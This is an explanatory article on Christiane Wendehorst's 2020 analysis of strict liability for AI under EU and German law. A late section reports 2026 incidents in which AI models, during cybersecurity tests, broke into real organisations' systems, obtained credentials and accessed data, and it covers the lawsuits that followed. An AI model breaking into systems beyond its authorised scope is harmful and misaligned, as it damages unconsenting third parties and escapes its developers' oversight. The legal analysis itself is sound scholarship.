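# Christiane Wendehorst's "Strict Liability for AI and other Emerging Technologies" (2020)

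## The article, its origins and the kinds of liability it compares

*Strict Liability for AI and other Emerging Technologies*, by Christiane Wendehorst, is about who should pay when artificial intelligence injures someone or damages their property. Wendehorst is professor of civil law at the University of Vienna. The 31-page article appeared in late 2020 in volume 11 of the peer-reviewed *Journal of European Tort Law*, as part of a special issue on liability for emerging digital technologies.

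Tort law is the part of private law that determines when one person must compensate another for harm outside any contract. The person who suffers a loss normally bears it, unless there is a good reason to shift it to someone else. The usual reason is fault, meaning that the other person acted intentionally or carelessly. Strict liability is an exception, under which a person must pay for harm caused by a risk in their charge, even if they took every care and nothing was wrong with their equipment. Most EU countries already hold car owners strictly liable, and Wendehorst asks whether lawmakers should extend strict liability to AI.

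Her answer is a qualified yes. AI can make fault or a defect so hard to prove that a lawmaker may have good reason to impose liability without requiring either, though only for a fairly narrow group of physical risks, and never on consumers who merely own the device. Towards the end she doubts whether a separate regime is worth the effort. A small change to the EU's existing law on defective products might work as well or better, with less disruption. The main benefit of a separate regime would then be symbolic, since it could raise public trust in AI and end national debates that might split the European market.

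### The Expert Group and Parliament's proposal

Wendehorst had already helped shape the debate she was writing about. In March 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies with two "formations". One dealt with the Product Liability Directive of 1985, the EU law that makes producers liable for defective products. The other, the New Technologies Formation, had a broader remit. Its 16 members were mainly academics and included Wendehorst. Only the New Technologies Formation (the Expert Group, for short) published a report.

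Its members met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and worked through practical cases, among them autonomous cars, smart homes, blockchains, healthcare applications and drones. They published their 34 findings in November 2019, in the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). Findings 9 to 12 concern the strict liability of operators:

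- Finding 9: strict liability suits technologies that, for example, people operate outside private surroundings and that can typically cause significant harm.
- Finding 10: the person who should pay is the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from running it.
- Finding 11: a device may have two operators, such as the owner of an autonomous car and the company that continuously supplies its software and maps. Liability should then fall on whichever of them has more control over the risk.
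- Finding 12: lawmakers may have to rethink the existing defences, because many of them presuppose a human in control. Several national traffic laws turn on the presence of a driver, for instance, and the "driver" of a fully autonomous car is more like a passenger.

The experts argued from equal treatment that people injured by similar dangers should have similar claims. They did not think that novelty alone justifies strict liability. They imagined a factory robot that carries heavy parts. Its sensors fail, and it leaves the building and hits a passer-by on the street. The passer-by should be able to recover damages from the factory without showing that anybody there was careless, even if the rules on motor vehicles do not cover the robot.

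Eleven months later, on 20 October, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation and supplied a complete draft. Under the draft, operators of "high-risk" AI systems would be strictly liable for harm these systems cause, except in cases of force majeure (an overwhelming outside event), and would have to carry insurance. An annex, which Parliament left blank, would list the high-risk systems, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months. Operators of all other AI systems would be liable only for fault, but courts would presume fault unless the operator disproved it. Wendehorst devotes much of her article to criticising this text.

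### Why victims struggle to prove a claim

Wendehorst considers talk of a "legal vacuum" around autonomous machines exaggerated. The Expert Group also found that national laws give victims at least basic protection. There is hardly any gap for self-driving cars, the most popular example. In *AI liability in Europe*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Wendehorst (2022) pointed out that the owner of a car is strictly liable in the vast majority of EU countries whether a person or a computer was driving, and that compulsory insurance covers this liability.

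Problems arise with machines that no special liability regime covers. In the same explainer, Wendehorst gives the example of a robot lawnmower that severely injures a child's feet. If a human gardener had been driving the mower, the family could easily have shown negligence and might also have had a claim against the gardener's employer. A robot cannot owe damages, and many courts refuse to treat its owner like an employer. The family must therefore show that the mower was defective or that the owner neglected a duty, perhaps by using the mower for the wrong task or failing to install updates. They must also show that this caused the injury. If they cannot, the child is worse off than if a careless gardener had caused the injury.

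Two features of AI, which Wendehorst calls autonomy and opacity, make such proof difficult. By autonomy she means limited predictability, not free will. In supervised machine learning, a developer gives a program labelled examples, and the program derives from them a rule for situations it has never met. Car software may have processed many images of oncoming traffic but none with a blazing sunset behind it. Testing may not expose this weakness. If the test images with a low sun always include lorries, the software can pass and still react to a small car at sunset in a way nobody predicted. Opacity is the difficulty of finding out afterwards why the software reacted that way. With deep learning in particular, experts may be unable to explain the behaviour, let alone trace it to a "defect" in the code or a mistake during development.

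Connected devices add problems that do not depend on AI. They are complex, because many components from different suppliers affect one another. They are also open, because updates and data feeds keep changing them after the sale. Their connections make them vulnerable to hackers. Blockchains raise another difficulty, since the risk may come from the interaction of very large numbers of people, many of them anonymous. Wendehorst therefore wants lawmakers to discuss strict liability for digital technology more broadly, not just for AI.

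### Safety rules and liability

One could try to leave the whole matter to liability: companies pay for the harm they cause, and so take whatever precautions are worth the money. Wendehorst associates this economic approach chiefly with the United States. Its best-known expression is the Learned Hand formula, under which a person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that safety guards for a fleet of robots would cost €10 million and would prevent injuries worth €8 million. On this calculation the company should leave the guards off and compensate the injured. Some economists would accept the result even if nobody compensated them, because society as a whole still comes out ahead.

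Wendehorst defends a different European tradition. She argues that death, injury and violations of fundamental rights do not reduce to a sum of money, and that attempts to calculate one often miss real harms, such as a general loss of trust among consumers. Liability can therefore replace safety rules only to a minimal extent, if at all. She would rather link the two, so that whoever was responsible for preventing a risk is also liable when it materialises. A company that can prove it met every applicable safety standard might get some protection from claims, while the victims of a company that ignored a standard might have less to prove. The Expert Group had proposed something similar for victims, with the burden of proof shifting when someone breaks a safety rule and the damage that follows is of the kind the rule was meant to prevent.

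### The possible forms of liability

The most radical proposal was to make the machine itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day receive "electronic personality", and reports that Saudi Arabia had made a robot called Sophia a citizen kept the idea in the news. Wendehorst rejects it, partly on the ethical ground that legal status for machines would blur the difference between human beings and things. Her practical objection is that a car liable for its own accidents could not compensate its victims if it owned nothing. If somebody gives the car funds or pays its insurance premiums, it would be simpler to make that person liable and let them buy the insurance. She suspects that electronic personhood might only give the people behind the machine extra protection from liability.

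The Expert Group reached the same conclusion in its finding 8, adding that the machine's funds would cap liability and that victims would then seek compensation from the people behind it anyway. By October 2020 the European Parliament had also come to regard legal personality for AI as unnecessary. The argument is hard to rebut as far as compensation goes, because a machine can pay victims only if a human or a company funds it. The experts left open whether legal status could have other uses, such as allowing an AI to sit on a company's board.

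Fault liability is the main basis of tort law in nearly every European country, and Wendehorst attributes many of the present difficulties to this heavy reliance on it. If a program behaves unpredictably and nobody can reconstruct why, a victim will rarely be able to show that a person was careless. Wendehorst would still keep fault liability for cases where someone clearly was careless. The Expert Group gives the example of a retailer that keeps flying delivery drones through a storm everyone expected. The retailer should be liable for that decision whatever other rules apply.

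Lawmakers can make fault liability tougher by presuming fault, as Parliament did in its draft for ordinary AI systems. Wendehorst hopes that this provision never becomes law. Except in cases of force majeure, an operator could avoid liability only by proving either that someone or something had activated the system without the operator's knowledge and despite all reasonable precautions, or that the operator had been diligent in all of several respects, including regularly installing all available updates. Taken literally, the rule would make an owner who had skipped an update liable even if the update could not have made any difference. It would also apply to ordinary consumers, such as the owner of a smart kitchen stove.

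Her reading is severe. She concedes that courts might use common sense to avoid the absurd result about updates, and the European Parliament stated in a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) that duties of care should differ between consumers and professionals. Even so, the consumer would be presumed to be at fault and would have to gather the evidence to rebut this. The Expert Group, by contrast, would have shifted the burden of proof only in particular situations, such as where victims faced disproportionate difficulty or cost in proving fault, or where someone had broken a safety rule or could not produce the machine's logged data.

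Another option is non-compliance liability, which requires someone to pay compensation because they broke a specific legal rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. For example, Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, lets people claim compensation for harm caused by breaches of the regulation. Wendehorst considers this model suitable in principle for new technologies. But it depends on a detailed set of legal duties, and in 2020 the EU had none for AI; the Commission proposed its AI Act only in April 2021. Some national legal systems also tend to require fault as well as a breach, which brings back the problem with fault-based liability.

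Defect liability makes someone pay because a thing in their sphere was unsafe or performed badly. Product liability is the main example. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, victims did not have to show that the producer was careless, but the product had to have been defective when it left the producer's hands. Member States could exempt producers where the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, and Wendehorst notes that this defence moves product liability back towards fault-based liability.

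Wendehorst wants to keep defect liability and make it work for digital products. One step would be to extend vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for the conduct of staff, to machines that do the same work. The Expert Group gave the example of a hospital whose surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction. In the experts' view, the hospital should be liable even though it took every possible care, just as it would be for a comparable error by a staff surgeon. Yet a victim who relies on a defect still has to find one, and opacity makes this difficult. In a network of connected devices, the victim may also be unable to tell whose component was defective.

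### What strict liability adds

Many lawyers call any liability without fault "strict", and the Expert Group used the word for producers' liability for defective products. Wendehorst reserves it for liability that rests more or less on causation alone, without fault, defect or breach of a rule. She considers it appropriate where serious or frequent harm can occur even though nobody did anything wrong and nothing was defective. It may also be appropriate where such failings exist but are so hard to prove that victims would go without proper compensation. Autonomy and opacity create this difficulty of proof.

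Wendehorst's best example is a smart garden watering system that floods the premises while the owner is away. The fault may lie in the system itself, in a humidity sensor that the owner bought separately, or in weather data from another company. Under defect liability, the victim has to find out which, and may never manage it. If the law attached strict liability to smart watering systems, the victim would only have to show that the water came out of the pipes, which is easy to see here. Whoever bore the liability would pay, even if the error lay with the sensor or the data, and could then try to recover the money from the supplier responsible.

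This arrangement moves the uncertainty to the dispute between the companies, and the Expert Group warned that a party seeking to recover its payment may find the technology just as opaque as the victim did. The victim is still better off, because they are paid before anyone settles the technical question. The example illustrates how strict liability works and is not a recommendation to impose it on garden equipment; the experts thought smart home appliances were generally poor candidates. The result also depends on who is liable. If the garden's owner were liable, a neighbour with a flooded cellar would have a claim, but the owner would have none for the damage at their own home.

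Strict liability does not help victims when causation is in doubt, for example when nobody can say whether the water came from the pipes or from a cloudburst. The Expert Group addressed this problem separately. Victims would generally still have to prove what harmed them, but the law could lighten that burden depending on factors such as how likely the technology was to have contributed and how far its workings could be reconstructed afterwards. Strict liability also does not help when the wrongdoer's identity is unknown, as may happen with a blockchain. Wendehorst suggests that the law would first have to require each such system to have an identified operator in the EU who could be made to pay.

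## Deciding which harms and devices to cover

Strict liability makes proof easier for victims, but it can also hold people liable who did nothing wrong. Wendehorst therefore does not want it to cover every harm AI might cause. She first asks which kinds of harm it should cover, and then how dangerous a device must be to be covered.

Wendehorst is concerned only with safety risks, meaning risks of harm to people or to things other than the product itself. An autonomous car that hits a pedestrian causes this kind of harm. If the car merely stops running, the buyer has received poor value for money, which is a matter for contract law.

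### Three tests for the kind of risk

The first test is whether the harm is physical, purely economic or social. Physical harm traditionally means death, injury and damage to property, and Wendehorst adds damage to data and to other digital systems. If faulty software erases a company's customer records in the cloud, she thinks the law should treat the loss like the destruction of a hard disk or paper files. She takes the same view if tax software crashes the company's customer management program. National tort laws had not settled this question in 2020, but she considers the distinction between data on the victim's own disk and data stored elsewhere outdated.

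Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from physical harm. Consumers who buy overpriced goods on an AI's recommendation suffer pure economic loss. A patient who loses earnings because medical software caused an operation to fail does not, because the lost earnings follow from a physical harm. Social harms include discrimination, manipulation and humiliation. Depression that meets the World Health Organization's diagnostic criteria counts as physical harm, while stress or anxiety short of an illness counts as social harm. The categories can overlap. For example, recruitment software that favours men discriminates against women and also costs them income.

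The next test is whether the technology leads to harm through another person's free decision. If a medical recommender system suggests the wrong diagnosis, the doctor still decides on the treatment. Wendehorst calls such a risk intermediated and all other risks direct.

Finally, she asks how closely the harm is connected with the product's purpose. Flooding is a typical risk of a smart watering system. A general risk is one that a whole class of products shares. For example, burglars might hack the watering system to reach the rest of the smart home and switch off the alarm, but they could do the same through a connected kettle or fridge. A cut from a sharp edge on the system's handle is an atypical risk, because unrelated products such as bags and vacuum cleaners also have handles.

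In Wendehorst's view, strict liability should cover physical harm, whether direct or intermediated, as long as the risk is typical or general. Her examples then come out as follows:

| Example | Kind of harm | Direct or intermediated | Connection with the product | Suited to strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smart watering system floods a house | Physical | Direct | Typical | Yes |
| A doctor follows a medical recommender's wrong diagnosis | Physical | Intermediated | Typical | Yes, with defences |
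| A burglar gets in through a hacked device | Physical | Intermediated | General | Yes |
| Someone cuts a finger on a sharp handle | Physical | Direct | Atypical | No |
| A hiring system advises against an applicant | Economic, or social if it discriminates | Intermediated | Typical | No |

A "yes" means that the harm is of the right kind, but the device must also be dangerous enough to justify strict liability. A garden watering system probably is not.

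Strict liability has to exclude atypical risks expressly, even when they cause a physical injury such as the cut finger. Fault liability and product liability do not need this exclusion because their requirements already filter out the claims that ought to fail. Under fault liability, the injured person could recover damages if the manufacturer had carelessly made a handle on which people would foreseeably cut themselves. Product liability would also apply if the handle was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Strict liability has no such filter, so without an express exclusion the owner of an AI-driven machine might have to pay for an injury that had nothing to do with the AI, while the owner of an ordinary machine with the same handle would not.

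Some risks also affect society as a whole. Wendehorst imagines a chatbot that spreads false information about COVID-19 and makes a million people ill. The health system might collapse, which is worse than a million separate illnesses. For such cases she recommends collective lawsuits and administrative or criminal penalties.

### Function and content

Wendehorst has no doubt that strict liability should cover hacking, the easier kind of intermediated risk. Victims often can't ever identify the hacker, so they would usually go without compensation if the law excluded harm done by third parties.

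With a recommender system, by contrast, a known person takes responsibility for the decision, and many things influence human decisions. Wendehorst imagines a doctor who makes a mistake because her husband has just left her. Nobody would make the husband compensate the patient. It is less clear what should happen if the doctor relied on an online medical database that misdescribed a disease's symptoms.

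Her solution is to distinguish a system's function from mere content. A medical recommender generates its diagnosis, much as a thermometer produces a reading. If a thermometer shows a normal temperature when the patient has a fever of 41 degrees, product liability can clearly apply, and she would treat the recommender the same way. A medical journal that publishes a mistaken article online only displays content, much like a printed book, so she would not extend strict liability to it.

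She would still allow a defence for recommender systems, with no liability if it was entirely unreasonable for the doctor to rely on the recommendation and the producer did not have to anticipate such use.

When Wendehorst wrote, a similar case was pending before the EU's highest court, and she made her view of published content subject to its ruling. A column in an Austrian newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, had recommended putting grated horseradish on the skin for rheumatic pain, but gave the time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher, lost in two courts and appealed to the Austrian Supreme Court, which asked the EU court whether the newspaper was a defective product under the 1985 Product Liability Directive.

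In *VI v KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that incorrect advice about horseradish did not make the newspaper that printed it a defective product. According to the court's summary, *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium. A product is defective because of its inherent characteristics, and the mistake was not a characteristic of the newspaper. The publisher might still be liable on other grounds, such as fault. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a case note in the *European Review of Private Law*, agrees with the result but not with all of the court's arguments.

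The result fits what Wendehorst wrote about the medical journal, although the court separated products from services and she separates function from content. The difference could matter for medical software. A defendant might argue that the diagnosis is also a service and that the software only delivers it. Wendehorst's thermometer example suggests a reply. A thermometer's purpose is to produce a reading, so a wrong reading shows that something is wrong with the thermometer. The court did not have to consider this, because a printed newspaper does not generate advice.

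Her line between function and content is harder to apply to chatbots. A chatbot that makes up a horseradish treatment would fall under function and a website that displays the old column under content, but a chatbot that finds and paraphrases the column is somewhere in between.

### Why strict liability stops at physical harm

Wendehorst gives two main reasons for limiting strict liability to physical harm. The first is that it is possible to establish objectively whether such harm has occurred. The second is that people do not readily accept a technology that damages health or property without compensation. But people often cause economic and social harm lawfully. A new bakery, for example, may take customers from an old one without owing it anything. The law generally intervenes only if the conduct was wrongful, as with fraud or discrimination, and strict liability removes that requirement.

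Parliament's 2020 proposal nevertheless covered "significant immaterial harm resulting in a verifiable economic loss". Wendehorst criticizes this with the example of a hiring system. Suppose such systems are on the list of high-risk AI, and one advises an employer not to hire an applicant. The advice is well-founded and non-discriminatory, but the applicant does not get the job and loses the salary. Since causation is the only threshold, the applicant would be entitled to full compensation. She concludes that possible claims would be endless and that insurers could hardly cover them.

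Her example assumes that Parliament would have put hiring systems on the list, which it left blank. She also acknowledges that other passages of the resolution were more cautious and called for further research. But a recital described immaterial harm in terms of considerable detriment, a demonstrable impairment of personal interests and a calculable economic loss. A fairly rejected applicant could plausibly show all three, and the text did not require anyone to have done anything wrong. A court might have found a way to dismiss the claim, but only by adding a condition that Parliament had not written.

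One could object that Wendehorst leaves out the harms that make AI a new problem. Machines have always injured people, but software that sorts job applicants or manipulates consumers on a large scale is more recent. She accepts much of this, and writes that social risks may be the most important risks of AI and the ones that most deserve lawmakers' attention. But she does not think strict liability is the right response to them. She suggests non-compliance liability instead, without working out what it would look like.

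She went further in a chapter that Cambridge University Press published in 2022, written after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. There she describes existing liability law as inadequate for social harm and suggests several remedies, each of which supplies the condition that was missing from Parliament's text:

- A business that uses AI to assess applicants or customers could be liable if the result fell short of the standard one can expect of a business performing that task. A fair rejection would meet the standard, whereas a biased one would not.
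- An extended form of product liability could make the provider pay if the system was less accurate or robust than its description or the state of comparable systems led people to expect.
- Anyone who engaged in a practice that the AI Act prohibits could be liable for the harm this caused.

She is more cautious about rules that only make a good result more likely, such as those on training data. If a developer trained a hiring system on poor data, courts could presume that the system was defective, but the poor data alone should not make the developer liable. She also concedes that product liability for violations of fundamental rights would be hard to design, because people agree much less on what counts as "safe" there than with physical injury.

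A rejected applicant would still struggle to find out why the software had rejected her. EU anti-discrimination law already requires the other side to prove there was no discrimination once a claimant has established facts that suggest it. Such a rule deals with the opacity of AI without making anyone liable for a fair decision, so Wendehorst's refusal to use strict liability here need not leave victims without help.

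### How dangerous a device must be

Even where the harm is physical, Wendehorst would not extend strict liability to every device. She names three factors that may justify narrowing the scope of a liability rule:

- the gravity of the risk;
- the likelihood that someone becomes liable despite having taken optimal precautions;
- the clarity, certainty and practicality of the law.

A company that makes delivery robots and takes every possible precaution is not at fault, so under fault liability it will never have to pay. The likelihood in the second factor is therefore zero, and exceptions would only complicate the law, so Wendehorst would apply fault liability to all cases. Under product liability, it might have to pay if a robot was defective despite the company's precautions, but that should be rare. This possibility may justify some limits on product liability, but not severe ones.

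If the company were strictly liable, it would have to pay whenever one of its robots knocked somebody over, even if nothing was wrong with the robot. Wendehorst accepts strict liability only where the risk is particularly grave and further practical reasons support it, such as the need to foster trust in a new technology.

The factors are not a formula, and the second cannot determine whether to impose strict liability, because it counts against doing so in every case. Wendehorst's argument establishes that lawmakers need a good reason to impose strict liability, and a stronger one than for other forms of liability.

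Parliament tried to pick out the serious cases with the term "high-risk". It defined this as a significant potential to cause harm in a way that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected", judged by the severity and likelihood of the harm, the system's autonomy, and the manner and context of its use. Wendehorst thinks that only physical danger should count for strict liability, although social and perhaps economic risks may well matter when AI systems are classified for safety regulation.

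The remaining systems are probably similar to the machines that many countries had already considered for strict liability before AI. Wendehorst writes that "for the time being" the candidates are primarily objects above a certain weight and speed that move outside confined spaces and can therefore endanger more people. She mentions delivery robots, large cleaning robots and big lawnmowers in public spaces, but gives no figures for weight or speed. Cars and larger drones should remain under their own legislation.

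In the 2022 chapter, Wendehorst explains why lawmakers could not simply borrow the list of high-risk systems from the proposed AI Act. Under the safety rules then planned, a small robot vacuum cleaner or a toy vehicle could count as high-risk. Such machines seldom cause serious injury unless they are defective or somebody uses them carelessly, for example by letting one run unsupervised in a retirement home, where residents may trip over it. She argues that if every business with a robot vacuum cleaner had to insure against strict liability, only the insurance industry would benefit.

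The criteria are sensible for machines in the street, but they exclude some of the cases that make the problem look urgent. The robot lawnmower that injures a child's feet, Wendehorst's example of a gap in the law, would probably not qualify if it was a small machine in a private garden. It is also unclear whether the criteria cover medical recommender systems. Wendehorst includes these when she sorts the kinds of risk, but software has no weight and does not move through public spaces. The words "primarily" and "for the time being" may leave room for software, but she does not explain how a lawmaker should decide which software is dangerous enough to include.

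### AI agents that entered companies' systems

This question became more pressing in 2026, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all disclosed that their AI models had got into the computer systems of real organisations during tests (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Wendehorst's article does not discuss such incidents, but one can apply her criteria to them.

Whether the harm was physical depends on what the agents did. If an agent erased a company's files or disabled its servers, Wendehorst would count this damage to data or digital systems as physical harm. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models obtaining credentials and accessing stored data, but not destroying any. Because copying data does not damage the original, a company that has to investigate a break-in and replace its passwords may have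 suffered only a pure economic loss. In her 2022 chapter, Wendehorst places data leaks in a grey zone between physical and intangible harm, and notes that data theft often leads indirectly to property damage.

The other two tests are easier to apply. The risk was direct because no third person decided to enter the systems, whereas in the burglary example a human hacker intervenes. The risk was also typical, at least for a model that had been told to break into computers as an exercise.

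The agents do not meet the criteria of weight and speed. One could argue that they fit the purpose behind those criteria, since an agent on the open internet may endanger more people than a cleaning robot in a park. But the software that strict liability should cover is hard to define. A lawmaker can specify kilograms and kilometres per hour, but a rule for "software capable of breaking into other systems" might cover most advanced AI models and many ordinary security tools. Wendehorst's third factor, legal clarity, therefore weighs against including such software.

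Victims may not need strict liability in these cases. Anthropic acknowledged that careful checks of internet access before the tests and real-time monitoring could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. If a company has neglected such precautions, a claim based on fault may succeed.

The first lawsuits, both in California, also allege wrongdoing. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It argues that the company "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to control its agents, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. In November the state's attorney general sued for public nuisance and unfair competition. The state alleges that OpenAI tested its models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its testing,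 as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major lab faces. The state is seeking an injunction, fines and the surrender of profits, none of which would directly compensate the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

Strict liability would matter more if an agent destroyed a company's data even though its developer had taken every reasonable precaution, or if nobody could work out what had gone wrong.

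## Deciding who should pay

Once lawmakers have decided that a device should be subject to strict liability, they must choose who pays for the harm it causes. For cars, most EU countries make the owner or keeper pay. National rules on aircraft, larger drones and nuclear plants follow the same pattern, and Wendehorst is reluctant to change it where it already applies.

### How Germany makes the keeper pay

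Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG), which dates from 1909, is a good example. Under section 7, a vehicle's keeper must pay if the vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property while in operation. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle on their own account, usually its owner.

The keeper can escape liability in cases of force majeure, but a failure of the automated driving system does not normally qualify. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that such a failure is part of the ordinary danger of running a vehicle.

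The keeper owes nothing under section 7 to people who were helping to operate the vehicle, and victims who were partly to blame may receive less. Someone who takes the car without permission is liable instead of the keeper, but both are liable if the keeper's own fault made the taking possible. The driver is liable alongside the keeper unless they prove that they were not at fault.

Section 12 limits what the keeper has to pay for a single accident, and the limits double if automated driving caused the damage:

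| Harm | Ordinary driving | Automated or autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death and injury, all victims together | €5 million | €10 million |
| Property damage, all owners together | €1 million | €2 million |

These amounts are the same as in the 2021 version of the *Road Traffic Act*, which Eileen Flügel translated into English. Commercial passenger transport has a higher limit if more than eight passengers are killed or injured. If the claims exceed the limit, each victim receives proportionally less. Suppose a driverless lorry injures 20 pedestrians with claims of €1 million each. Each would receive €500,000 under the Act and would need another legal basis, such as fault, to claim the rest.

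Since 2021 Germany has also had rules for vehicles that drive without a driver in approved areas. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to remotely switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. The keeper must maintain the vehicle's systems and make sure that someone supervises it. The law presumes that a driver was at fault, but victims who sue a technical supervisor have to prove fault. The keeper's strict liability therefore matters more when there is no driver. Victims can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer, so they do not have to wait for someone to work out why the software failed.

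### The three candidates

Wendehorst considers it unrealistic to make distributors, online marketplaces or ordinary users strictly liable as a rule, partly because of the insurance they would need. That leaves the producer, the frontend operator and the backend operator.

The argument for making the producer pay is that it has control over the product. It designs the AI, decides on updates and further machine learning, and has the most influence over how the product interacts with other devices. Product safety law already requires producers to put safe products on the market and to act if a product later turns out to be dangerous. Making the producer strictly liable would therefore link safety and liability, as Wendehorst wants. But if producers were liable for AI-driven cars and owners for all other cars, car accidents would fall under two different liability regimes.

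The frontend operator is the owner or long-term user who decides how to use the device, bears the economic risk of running it, and benefits from it. This party controls how often the device exposes other people to danger. In Wendehorst's example, someone who commutes in an autonomous car every day creates a much greater risk than someone who uses the same model to go shopping once a week.

Some invented figures make the point clearer. Suppose that a car has one accident per million trips and that each accident costs €500,000. The expected loss per year is

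trips per year × accidents per trip × cost per accident

An owner who makes ten trips a week, or 520 a year, creates an expected loss of €260. For an owner who makes one trip a week, or 52 a year, the expected loss is €26. The cars are equally safe, but the first owner imposes ten times as much risk on others.

The owner, as frontend operator, controls the first factor in the formula, and the producer mainly controls the second, the accident rate. If the producer halves that rate with a software update, the expected losses fall to €130 and €13 without either owner doing anything. A lawmaker therefore can't determine from the calculation whether the owner or the producer should pay.

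Insurance weakens the argument from exposure further. If an insurer charged both owners the same annual premium, each would pay €143 (ignoring the insurer's costs), and an extra trip wouldn't raise their premium even though it added 50 cents to the expected loss. A premium based on distance would avoid this problem. But a producer or software company could also charge by the trip, which would give the owner a reason to drive less without making them liable.

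The backend operator is the party that continuously defines a technology's features and supplies data and support, such as the company behind an autonomous car's software. Wendehorst introduced the terms "frontend operator" and "backend operator" in her work for the Expert Group, and Parliament adopted "backend operator" in its 2020 proposal. The more autonomous a device is, the less the frontend operator has to do. They may only enter a destination or give a robot its next task, while the backend operator's updates shape how the device carries out the instruction.

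Making the backend operator liable also has the practical advantage that most EU countries could largely do so by extending their existing rules on owners. However, Wendehorst warns that those rules contain defences and exceptions that may not suit digital technology, so she would prefer harmonised EU rules. For example, German law has an exception for people who help to operate a vehicle, and it is unclear whether this should cover a passenger who only types an address into a driverless car.

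### Existing and new kinds of device

Wendehorst considers the candidates for liability evenly matched. She chooses between them by asking which solution would make the law certain, coherent and practical, and reaches different answers for two groups of devices.

For devices that most countries already subject to strict liability, such as cars and larger drones, Wendehorst would keep the same rules whether or not the device contains AI. A pedestrian's broken leg is the same injury whether the software or the brakes failed. She finds separate regimes for different levels of automation unconvincing, especially if victims might then receive different amounts.

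German law does not quite meet this standard. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the liability limits for automated driving are higher to make up for the increased risk. But someone whose injuries cost €8 million could recover the full amount under the Act if an automated system caused the accident, and only €5 million if a human was driving. The difference matters only in very serious accidents, and a victim who can prove fault may claim more. Still, it is hard to see why a person hit by a conventional car should have the lower limit.

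Another German distinction fits Wendehorst's approach better, because she accepts that the thresholds of weight and speed may be lower for AI-driven vehicles. Section 7 does not normally apply to vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour, but it does apply to the Act's driverless vehicles in autonomous operation. It therefore covers a slow driverless shuttle but not an equally slow forklift truck with a human driver. Wendehorst would like the EU to harmonise strict liability for motor vehicles and aircraft generally, including those without AI.

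Under the same regime, Wendehorst would still allow lawmakers to move liability to the backend operator above a certain level of automation. She mentions levels 4 and 5 on the usual scale from 0 to 5. A level 4 car can drive itself under certain conditions and bring itself to a safe stop, and a level 5 car can drive itself wherever a competent human could.

At these levels, the company that runs the system could enter the car in the national vehicle register, insure it and recover the premiums through its fees. If several companies provided backend services, one would have to be designated as responsible. In case of doubt, particularly if there was no register, the law should treat the producer, or the representative responsible for product safety, as the backend operator.

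New kinds of device, such as delivery robots, usually have no established liability regime to preserve. Lawmakers would be imposing strict liability because of the risks of the AI, which the producer or backend operator mostly controls. Wendehorst would therefore make one of them liable from the start.

She also has a practical reason. Parliament's list of high-risk systems could change every six months. Suppose a cleaning company buys ten robots that are not on the list. If the Commission later adds them, the company has to notice and adjust its insurance, and it might have to do so again if the Commission removes them. A producer can more easily follow the rules for its own products and spread the cost over all its customers.

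A lawmaker could reduce this problem by giving long notice of changes. In *Product Liability in the Age of AI*, the Munich legal scholar Mayrhofer proposes a general clause instead of a list. It would make manufacturers strictly liable for particularly dangerous products and let the courts decide which products those are. This would be less predictable, but she argues that manufacturers already have to guess whether a court will consider their products defective. This argument would not work for the cleaning company, which has no comparable experience of assessing products. A flexible regime is therefore another reason to make the manufacturer liable.

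### Why consumers should not pay

Wendehorst writes that consumers should "under no circumstances" face this new kind of strict liability, because they can hardly be expected to follow changes to an EU list and update their insurance, except perhaps in the rare event that an entirely new technology arrives. If lawmakers make the frontend operator liable, she would normally limit liability to professionals. Private car owners would still fall under the existing rules for motor vehicles, and their compulsory insurance covers the risk.

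She rejects article 8 of Parliament's 2020 proposal, the presumption of fault for ordinary AI systems, for similar reasons. The article would have required consumers to install every update, regardless of their digital skills and even if the seller had not led them to expect this task. It might also have exposed them to claims they would hardly ever face under national law.

Wendehorst suspects that some supporters of article 8 wanted to prevent EU countries from introducing stricter liability themselves, while others mistakenly thought that the article would benefit consumers. The article would make it easier for a consumer injured by a neighbour's robot lawnmower to obtain compensation, but the neighbour is a consumer too, and may have no insurance for such a claim. Making the producer liable instead would help the victim without putting the neighbour's savings at risk.

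### Would it be simpler to make the manufacturer pay?

Some scholars would go further than Wendehorst and hold manufacturers liable for autonomous cars as well. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) argues that because the same algorithms will drive a manufacturer's whole fleet, the manufacturer rather than the user determines how the cars behave. This makes the manufacturer the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost.

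Mayrhofer quotes Gerhard Wagner, a German professor of private law, who also wants liability to fall on "the party that still exercises some control over the digital system". She adds that machine learning reduces the manufacturer's control, but that the manufacturer usually still has more influence than the user because it chooses the algorithms and training data. Manufacturers can also insure themselves or raise their prices, so users pay a share anyway.

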